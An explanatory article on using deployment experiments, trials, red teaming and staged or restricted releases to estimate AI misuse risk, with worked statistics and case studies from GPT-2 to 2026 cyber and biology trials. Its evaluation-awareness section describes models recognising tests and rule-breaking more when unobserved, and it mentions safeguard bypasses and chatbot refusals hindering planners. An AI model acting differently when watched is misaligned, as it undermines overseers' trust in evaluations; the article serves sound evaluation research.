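# Deployment experiments as evidence about AI risk, before and after release

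## What a deployment experiment is and what it measures

A deployment experiment puts an AI system into real or closely reproduced use, under conditions the investigators set, and measures the misuse or harm that results. The system may be a chatbot or an agent, which is an AI model that takes actions over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Companies run these experiments to help decide whether to release a product. Academics and public bodies run them to find out how a product affects people, often after it is on sale.

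Most published evidence about AI safety comes from sources other than deployment experiments, and much of it comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It is cheap, and anyone can rerun it on a new model, but no users take part and the questions may not resemble what users ask. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, says that good standard tests are difficult to build because research benchmarks do not capture the complexities of the real world.

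In red teaming, testers try to make a system behave badly. This can prove that a failure is possible and show how to produce it, but it doesn't measure how often the failure occurs in ordinary use. A tester who breaks a model on the fortieth attempt has learned little about how many ordinary users will encounter the same failure, because testers choose inputs that are likely to cause one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes such prompts, along with handwritten and synthetic ones, as a "deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs".

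In passive monitoring, a company reads its logs, complaints and incident reports after release. This captures real harm at full scale, but the company has not set any experimental conditions, so it has nothing to compare the harm with. If 500 people who committed fraud had used a chatbot, the company cannot tell from the logs how many would have committed fraud without it.

The EU's AI Act defines a similar concept, "testing in real-world conditions", as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation (European Commission, *Article 3*). This is narrower than a deployment experiment, which can take place in a laboratory that reproduces use closely enough and often concerns misuse rather than the intended purpose.

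### The main designs

- In a participant trial, people carry out a task with or without the AI system and researchers compare how they do. It can come before or after release.
- In an A/B test, a company gives a random share of its users a new version of a product and leaves the rest on the old one. The product is already live, but the new version has not yet reached everybody.
- In a staged release, a developer makes a system available in steps, by model size or by group of users, and watches each step before taking the next. The evidence arrives during the release itself.
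- In a replay of past traffic, researchers feed stored conversations to a new model and count the failures in its answers, as in the deployment simulation of OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It comes before release.
- In a trial on live systems, an agent works on real websites, shops or networks while investigators record what it does. It can come before or after release.

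Participant trials and A/B tests normally assign people to groups at random. A staged release normally does not, but it can come close if server capacity or geography, rather than users' eagerness, decides who gets the system first. The people still waiting then make a reasonable comparison group. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run trials of AI systems, one of whom called phased rollouts an underused opportunity for this reason.

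### Risk, and the part of it an experiment can measure

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. *The Singapore Consensus* describes the purpose of risk assessment in the same two terms. The simplest version multiplies them, so a harm with a one in 100 chance of killing 1,000 people has an expected toll of ten deaths.

An experiment rarely measures that whole product. Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot helps untrained people break into computer networks. It recruits 200 volunteers and gives them a day to get into a practice network. A hundred of them may use the chatbot and web search, and the other hundred may use only web search. If 30 people in the first group get in and 20 in the second, the chatbot's uplift is 10 percentage points. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools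 they would otherwise have.

The probability of real harm depends on at least two things, the chance that somebody tries and the chance that the attempt works, and the trial provides evidence only about the second. An uplift of 10 percentage points means about 100 more successes a year if 1,000 untrained people attempt such break-ins, but only about one if ten people do. The trial also doesn't measure severity, because a break-in to a practice network does its owner no harm. The harmless setting is deliberate, and most experiments have a similar one. For example, a replay of old conversations can show how often a model writes something dangerous, but nobody acts on the replayed answers. To estimate risk from such results, somebody has to supply the missing factors from crime statistics, expert judgement or guesswork.

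### Reading the result of a trial

The volunteers with web search alone are the control group. They do not get the system under test, so their results show what would have happened without it. Researchers assign volunteers to groups at random because, if volunteers chose for themselves, the keener or more skilled ones might pick the chatbot, and their skill would look like an effect of the chatbot. A randomized controlled trial is a study that assigns people at random to a treatment or control group, so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the treatment.

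Chance also affects the result. With 30 successes against 20, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about −2 to +22 percentage points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. This interval includes zero, so the trial has not shown that the chatbot helps, but it also includes an uplift of 22 points, which would more than double the success rate. A press release reporting only "no significant uplift" would therefore be accurate but give a regulator very little information.

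Low statistical power is a common problem in these trials. Power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If a chatbot raises participants' success rate from 20% to 30%, a trial with 100 people in each group will detect the effect only about 37% of the time at the usual 5% significance threshold. Reaching 80% power takes nearly 300 people per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims about AI, which raises the requirement to about 500 per group. Real trials tend to be much smaller. Paskov and colleagues found a median of 110 total participants across the 16 studies they discussed.

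Some researchers think uplift studies should not aim for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), whose team ran volunteers through a test protocol, argues that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for these studies and that they should describe in detail how the AI system changes what people do. On this view, regulators do not currently face a yes-or-no decision that needs a single number. The argument holds for a study meant to explain how a chatbot helps, but it fails when a company cites the study as reassurance, because a small trial would often find no effect even if the danger were real.

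A precise answer can still be wrong or beside the point, and researchers sort the ways this happens under the heading of validity.

An experiment has internal validity if it identifies a causal effect within its own setting. In the break-in trial, the obvious threat is cheating, because people in the control group can easily open a chatbot. If a quarter of them do and gain as much from it as the treatment group did, the control group's success rate rises to 22.5% and the measured uplift shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. Excluding the cheaters does not fix this, because they may differ from people who don't cheat. Researchers usually compare the groups as originally randomized, report the difference as the effect of having access, and estimate the effect of actual use separately. A silent update to the chatbot halfway through the study would also threaten internal validity, because the volunteers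 would no longer all receive the same treatment.

External validity is whether the result holds for other people, places, times and models. The volunteers may be students who take part for a day, while a criminal has a motive, months to work and perhaps a better model next year. A trial measures how well people use AI for a task today. One of the experts in the interviews complained that studies often confuse this with how well people would use it a few years after launch, when everybody has had practice.

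An experiment has construct validity if it measures the harm or ability that matters for the decision. For example, a trial might use success at getting into a practice network as a proxy for the ability to do damage. If no defenders are watching that network, noisy methods may succeed that a real security team would stop within minutes. The trial may also leave out the methods that matter most, and finding no uplift on one route into a network does not rule out uplift on others.

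Strength in one kind of validity does not make up for weakness in another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes the result of a flawless randomized trial of the wrong outcome as "a credible answer to the wrong question". It also proposes wording that limits a claim to what the evidence supports. For the break-in trial, the claim would read roughly: among 200 untrained volunteers attacking one practice network over one day, access to this version of the chatbot changed the success rate by an estimated 10 points (95% interval −2 to +22), compared with web search alone.

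### The arithmetic of rare harms

An uplift of 10 points is a large effect on a common outcome. But many of the harms that worry regulators are so rare that they usually don't occur during an experiment.

If a failure has probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. So the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators also rely on this rule when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect.

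| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound still allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | about 0.58% | 5.8 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 100 |

The first row is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The last row is for a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which Williams and colleagues use as an example of a catastrophe that a test of a million conversations would probably miss. The chance of seeing it at least once in such a test is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 10%. Over a billion conversations it would occur about 100 times, which is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this formula to chatbots and warns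 that the result depends heavily on what counts as a failure.

The rule of three can set the bound too low because it assumes that the investigators notice every failure. If an automated grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that reports no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, so a thousand answers to the same prompt can't be counted as a thousand samples of what the public asks.

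In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a test without a failure should change someone's beliefs by comparing two hypotheses: a worrying failure rate and a rate half as high. If the worrying rate is 1%, 520 clean trials cut the odds in its favour by a factor of nearly 14, which is strong evidence against it. If it is 0.1%, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.77, so someone who started at even odds would still give the worrying rate a probability of about 43%. If it is below roughly 1.4 failures per 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials cannot halve the odds. Kaur argues that safety tests are still useful, because they work well for common failures and a developer can calculate in advance which failure rates a test is large enough to address.

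One way around the limit is to use a test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones. If a red-teaming campaign would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one only once in ten, a single unsuccessful attempt would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand failure. Kaur chose those success rates for illustration, however, and a campaign that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence of safety.

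Another approach is extrapolation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a bad answer, rather than only recording whether it did. This probability is often tiny but above zero, even for a query the model nearly always refuses. The highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so the researchers fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. In the misuse experiments, another model wrote all the queries, so the result supports forecasting to a larger number of queries but doesn't show whether the forecasts would hold for real users.

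A third approach, still immature, is to steer a model towards its own rare failures and study them directly. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), no earlier training method beat a simple baseline in which researchers sample answers until the behaviour appears by chance, then fine-tune the model on those answers. When the failure rate is one in 10 million, the sampling takes most of the effort.

### Evaluation awareness

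These calculations assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, puts that assumption in doubt. Williams and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real ChatGPT traffic. The clues were mundane, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

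Figures like these depend on how researchers collect them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of model to produce the "real use" transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in measured awareness, enough to change how models ranked.

A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and the evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1% between how often they complied with requests when they appeared to be under observation and when they did not. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), however, cites experiments on covert rule-breaking in which models misbehaved less when they reasoned openly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language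 Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. The size of the distortion probably varies between models and between tests, which makes it hard to correct for. This is one of the better reasons to experiment under real conditions of use, where models have fewer cues that they are being tested.

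### Realism and the harm an experiment can do

An experiment on real people or real systems can cause the harm it is meant to detect. Williams and colleagues note that if an unreleased model acts as an agent on live systems, it may leak sensitive information or make damaging changes during the evaluation.

By the rule of three, investigators need about 3/*p* exposures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm with probability *p*. However rare the harm is, they should expect about three cases over that many exposures. For a harm that affects one user in 100,000, this means exposing 300,000 people and expecting three of them to suffer it. Telling those three cases apart from similar misfortunes in a control group would take many more exposures. Causing a few cases is acceptable when the harm is a rude answer from a chatbot but not when it is a death, so for the gravest harms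 investigators use practice networks, harmless stand-ins for dangerous materials, and simulated tools, and accept the resulting loss of external and construct validity.

The AI Act allows some live testing before a product goes on the market. Under *Article 60*, which covers high-risk systems, a provider must get the national market surveillance authority to approve its testing plan, although in many cases 30 days without a reply count as approval. The provider must also register the test, which may last up to six months and be extended once for up to another six. According to *Recital 141*, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lawmakers required such safeguards, including informed consent, because of what a test might do to individuals. Consent protects participants, but asking for it also reveals that they are in an experiment, and people who know that may trust the system less,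 watch it more closely or behave better than they otherwise would.

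## Releasing a model in stages: GPT-2 and restricted releases since

One way to limit the possible harm from a live test is to release the model in stages. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it. The company had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values a model learns in training. It published the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Each time it published the weights, the file containing these parameters, so anyone could download the model and run it without OpenAI seeing how they used it.

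In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. Larger models tend to write more coherent text, so the company planned to use what it learned from each size when deciding whether to release the next.

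Between releases, OpenAI staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They considered three kinds of abuser: unskilled people acting from ideology or curiosity, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state hackers. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, and a few explicit plans. But these people seemed to know little about machine learning, and nobody appeared to be writing code to carry out the ideas. The discussion, which OpenAI attributed to press coverage of the February announcement, had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues admit that monitoring forums is a poor way to detect state hackers, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

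OpenAI also shared the unreleased versions with outside researchers under legal agreements. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and each of the four resulting models produced propaganda that fairly consistently matched the ideology of its training text. This showed that an extremist group could misuse the model, but not that any group had done so.

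### The credibility surveys and the detectors

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch tested how credible readers found GPT-2's news stories. In an early survey, which used samples a person had picked as the better ones, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*.

The later survey used stories that no person had selected. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Combined scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter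 model and 6.91 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The gap between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI wrote that the small increase made it more inclined to release the largest. OpenAI read too much into this result. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more respondents, and they noted that the largest model's best stories scored higher than the next-largest model's best. A propagandist can discard the bad stories, so the best ones matter more than the average. The researchers also tested the models one after another instead of assigning readers to them at random, so differences between the groups of readers may have affected the scores. Readers' ratings of single stories are also only indirect evidence about the harm OpenAI feared, which was cheap disinformation in bulk.

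A simple statistical classifier could tell GPT-2's unrestricted output from human writing 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest. A better detector, built on another language model, reached about 95% for the largest, still below the 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy that OpenAI had written in August a detector would probably need in real use.

OpenAI tested its detectors on equal amounts of human and machine text, but on most websites in 2019 nearly all the text was human. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-2 writes one post in 100 and a detector classifies 95% of posts of either kind correctly. Out of 10,000 posts, it will flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six flags will be false. Unreliable detection also weakened OpenAI's monitoring, since a campaign that used GPT-2 competently might have looked like ordinary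 spam.

OpenAI released the full model in November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had said in August that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plans, but it never said what finding would be bad enough to do so. It went ahead despite the extremist propaganda and the shortfall in detection. OpenAI also had other reasons to publish. More than five groups had told it that they had replicated GPT-2, other developers had released larger models since August, and it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release. It is hard to say how much the evidence about misuse affected the decision.

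### How much silence is worth

GPT-2's staged release had no control group, so if the number of fake reviews had doubled in the summer of 2019, nobody could have said how much of the increase was due to the model. A steady number wouldn't have ruled out an effect either, because the model might have replaced human writers and made each review cheaper to produce.

Nor did OpenAI know how likely it was to notice misuse, which determines what its silence is worth. The following numbers are invented. Imagine 100 releases like this one, and suppose that serious misuse follows 30 of them. If monitors notice it 40% of the time, they catch 12 cases and miss 18. They also hear nothing after the 70 harmless releases, assuming they raise no false alarms. Silence therefore follows 88 releases, of which 18 involve serious misuse, and the probability of misuse has dropped only from 30% to about 20%. In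 symbols, with *p* for the prior probability and *d* for the chance of noticing:

P(misuse | silence) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*]

If monitors would notice 90% of the time, silence lowers the probability to about 4%. If they would notice only 5% of the time, which may be too high for state hackers, it stays at 29%. Nine months of silence could therefore be fair evidence about amateurs on public forums but almost none about intelligence agencies. Solaiman and colleagues drew roughly this distinction when they concluded that low-skilled actors were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought, but did not rule out work by criminal groups or states. OpenAI could have estimated *d* by hiring a team to run a harmless imitation campaign and checking whether its monitors noticed.

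A third weakness is that early users differ from later ones. In February 2019, using GPT-2 took some programming skill. By May, a website called Talk to Transformer let people use it by typing in a box, and Solaiman and colleagues expected the skill needed for misuse to keep falling. The models also differed between stages. A lack of reported misuse after the release of a 774-million-parameter model is evidence about a model twice the size only if the larger model offers abusers little that is new.

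### Restricted releases in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were staging some releases by giving certain users access first, instead of releasing smaller models first. Customers used the models through online services and did not receive the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. It offered the model to companies including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. On the launch page, *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. InfoQ (2026) reported that the findings would also inform later releases of Claude, and that some readers, remembering GPT-2,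 wondered whether the restriction was marketing.

The first update on the programme, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model reported 6,202 flaws it rated as serious. Reviewers, most of them from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Repairs went much more slowly. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down.

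Outsiders could check only part of this, because Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw until users have had time to install a fix. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the company's claims with its public ledger. Of 26,153 claimed findings, 2,736 appeared in the ledger and 202 had been fixed. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

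This is useful evidence about what the model can do and how slowly people repair software, but very weak evidence about misuse. Apple and JPMorganChase have little reason to use the model to attack power stations, so they would have used it responsibly whether its public release was going to be harmless or disastrous.

Anthropic changed the programme in response to the results. It added about 150 organisations, many in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2 June 2026). It also said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

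General release depended on safeguards that Anthropic, in the same announcement, said it had yet to develop. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic justified the change by citing red teaming in which outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, had made progress towards one in a short trial. Security partners continued to get a version with fewer restrictions, called Mythos 5.

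Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws and that such a narrow bypass did not justify a recall. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 US companies and agencies return to Mythos 5. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests.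 By October, security teams could apply for one of three levels of access, as described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

OpenAI began from a more permissive position, because it considered its safeguards good enough to release its current models broadly. It restricted only versions trained to refuse less security work. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which started in February 2026, verifies the identity of people who defend computer systems. In April, OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered the most thoroughly vetted a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The company said that careful deployment would teach it about the benefits and risks of particular models and help it resist jailbreaks. But it did not report the rate of misuse among the people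 it had already verified, so readers cannot tell whether experience with them justified the expansion. OpenAI later extended the programme to GPT-5.5 and explained how a user's level of access affects the model's answers.

### The argument over learning by release

Supporters of gradual release say it gives developers and society more time. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey of the field, OpenAI hoped that releasing GPT-2 gradually would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Real users also try things that no tester would think of, and a small first stage limits how many people are harmed as a result. By the rule of three, if a failure harms one user in 10,000, a release to 30,000 people would probably reveal it, with about three people harmed. A release to 100 million people at once would harm about 10,000. The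 advantage disappears if nobody reports the three cases, or if the harm takes longer to appear than the gap between stages.

Developers are more likely to notice misuse of hosted models, which run on servers they control. Anthropic keeps records of all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI may limit access to its more permissive models where it cannot see how customers use them. Measures like these raise *d* in the calculation above, so a month with no detected misuse should reassure a developer more if the model is hosted than if users have downloaded it. They don't help detect misuse that looks like legitimate work.

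Critics object that nobody can recall weights once other people have copied them. A developer who discovers a danger after publishing a model can only withhold later ones. A leak can also cut a staged release short. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

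One reply is to start with hosted access, which a company can withdraw, as Anthropic did within hours in June 2026. Withdrawal prevents further harm but does not undo harm already done. OpenAI rolled back a faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025 only after users had received it. Solaiman and colleagues also reply that motivated people can replicate a model whether or not its developer releases it. In June 2026, Anthropic similarly forecast that many rivals would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Replication does make the ability to recall a model less valuable, but it takes money and skill that most would-be abusers lack, and a delay of even six months gives defenders time to patch. The objection therefore still holds against publishing a dangerous model's weights, but it has less force against GPT-2's early stages, because the model that OpenAI could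 not recall was small and weak.

The other complaint is that releasing a model to learn about its risks can harm people who never agreed to take part. Someone who loses money to an AI-written email didn't volunteer to help a company study fraud, and the company keeps the revenue. Even Project Glasswing, which was meant to protect the public, left some volunteer programmers with more reports than they could handle. Defenders of the practice reply that withholding a model also harms people, because security teams go without a tool that would help them. Anthropic offered Glasswing participants up to $100 million in usage credits and pledged $4 million to open-source security organisations, so it bore some of the cost.

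Stricter vetting of early users protects the public, but the developer learns less about how criminals would behave, as Glasswing illustrates. The 2021 survey proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. This would bring a wider range of uses to light, and reviewers could publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would cut off their access. The board would not compensate people harmed by a release, and its members would still have to decide how much risk to accept on the public's behalf. After the June suspension, Anthropic made a more limited promise to give US government testers access to its most capable models and their safeguards before broad release.

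## A laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology

Unlike a staged release, a laboratory trial can have a control group, and it can take place before anybody attempts an attack. Such trials are especially valuable in biology, where AI developers fear that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a weapon. By early 2025, models were beating specialists in written tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. But a model that can answer such questions may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory.

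Earlier trials mostly tested written plans. For *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and some in each group also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, answers from experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those from experts without it. The difference for students was 0.25 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, published the same year, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research institute RAND had 36 people plan hypothetical attacks. They found little difference between those with and without a chatbot, although the chatbots' refusals hindered the people using them. A plan that looks plausible can fail in practice, so neither study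 could show whether AI helps people do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology. The trial was the largest of its kind, and the earlier hands-on studies the paper cites had at most about ten participants.

### The design

The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI, and the other 76 the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

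The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. This removed one of the problems RAND had faced, because refusals can hide what a model can do. It also means the trial measured the help available from unprotected models rather than from the products the public gets.

In the control group, filters on the network and on each laptop blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Both groups could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers banned email and messaging because participants could otherwise have asked a biologist for help. Only four people in the control group later admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. Cheating therefore probably did not seriously threaten the trial's internal validity.

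The participants knew which group they were in, but the people judging their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together before passing them to the assessors. The statistician and data analysts also did not know the group assignments.

The trial had five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The middle three made up the core sequence, a stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. All the tasks used low-risk materials, and nobody combined the tasks into a single working procedure, so the trial did not train anyone to make a dangerous virus.

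Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of the whole core sequence as their main outcome. They later lowered the standard for success in virus production and switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers, but made both changes before learning who was in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board and commented on the design, but had no authority over the design.

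### The results

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three-quarters of the time.

Results for the individual tasks looked better for AI, as the trial's organiser, the non-profit Active Site, showed in its own summary.

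| Task | Internet and AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| Core sequence | 5% | 7% |

The clearest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. The P value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The AI group also finished this task about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it, with a P value of 0.025.

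That last figure is not proof. People who keep attending may differ from people who drop out, and AI may affect who stays, so the comparison loses some of the protection of random assignment. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 19%. The tests were also one-sided, so they could only detect evidence that AI helped. A two-sided test of the cell culture result for all participants would give a P value of roughly 0.1.

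The researchers then divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people had reached each one. The AI group was ahead at every step except the final step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's summary counts 16 steps out of 17.) This is weaker evidence than being ahead in 21 of 22 independent comparisons, because somebody who reaches the fifth step of a task has also reached the first four, so a few capable people can put their group ahead at many steps. A statistical model that accounted for how far each person got still gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

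Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

### What the trial could have detected

The difference between the groups was not significant, but the trial could have missed a real effect of AI, especially with so few successes in either group. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8% to 6.6%.

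Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. The tasks were much harder than their pilot tests had suggested, so the trial had far less power than planned.

A short calculation shows how much less. Let *p*₁ be the control group's true completion rate, *p*₂ the AI group's, and *n* the number of people in each group. By a normal approximation, a one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when

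*p*₂ − *p*₁ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*}

The 1.645 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.842 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.066 and *n* = 76, the two sides are equal at *p*₂ ≈ 0.20, where the square root is about 0.054 and the right-hand side about 0.134. AI would therefore have had to roughly triple the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 20%, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

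Hong and colleagues' own figures are similar. They estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the approximation above, a trial would need about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate, and about 1,300 per group for a 1.4-fold increase. The actual trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to Righetti, one of its senior authors.

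The trial is more informative about how many novices succeed with AI than about how much of their success is due to it. Four successes among 77 people give a 95% interval for the AI group's true completion rate of about 2% to 13%, which is below what many experts expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results before they were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million.

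Virologists were furthest from the result, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, though they also expected AI to help more than it did.

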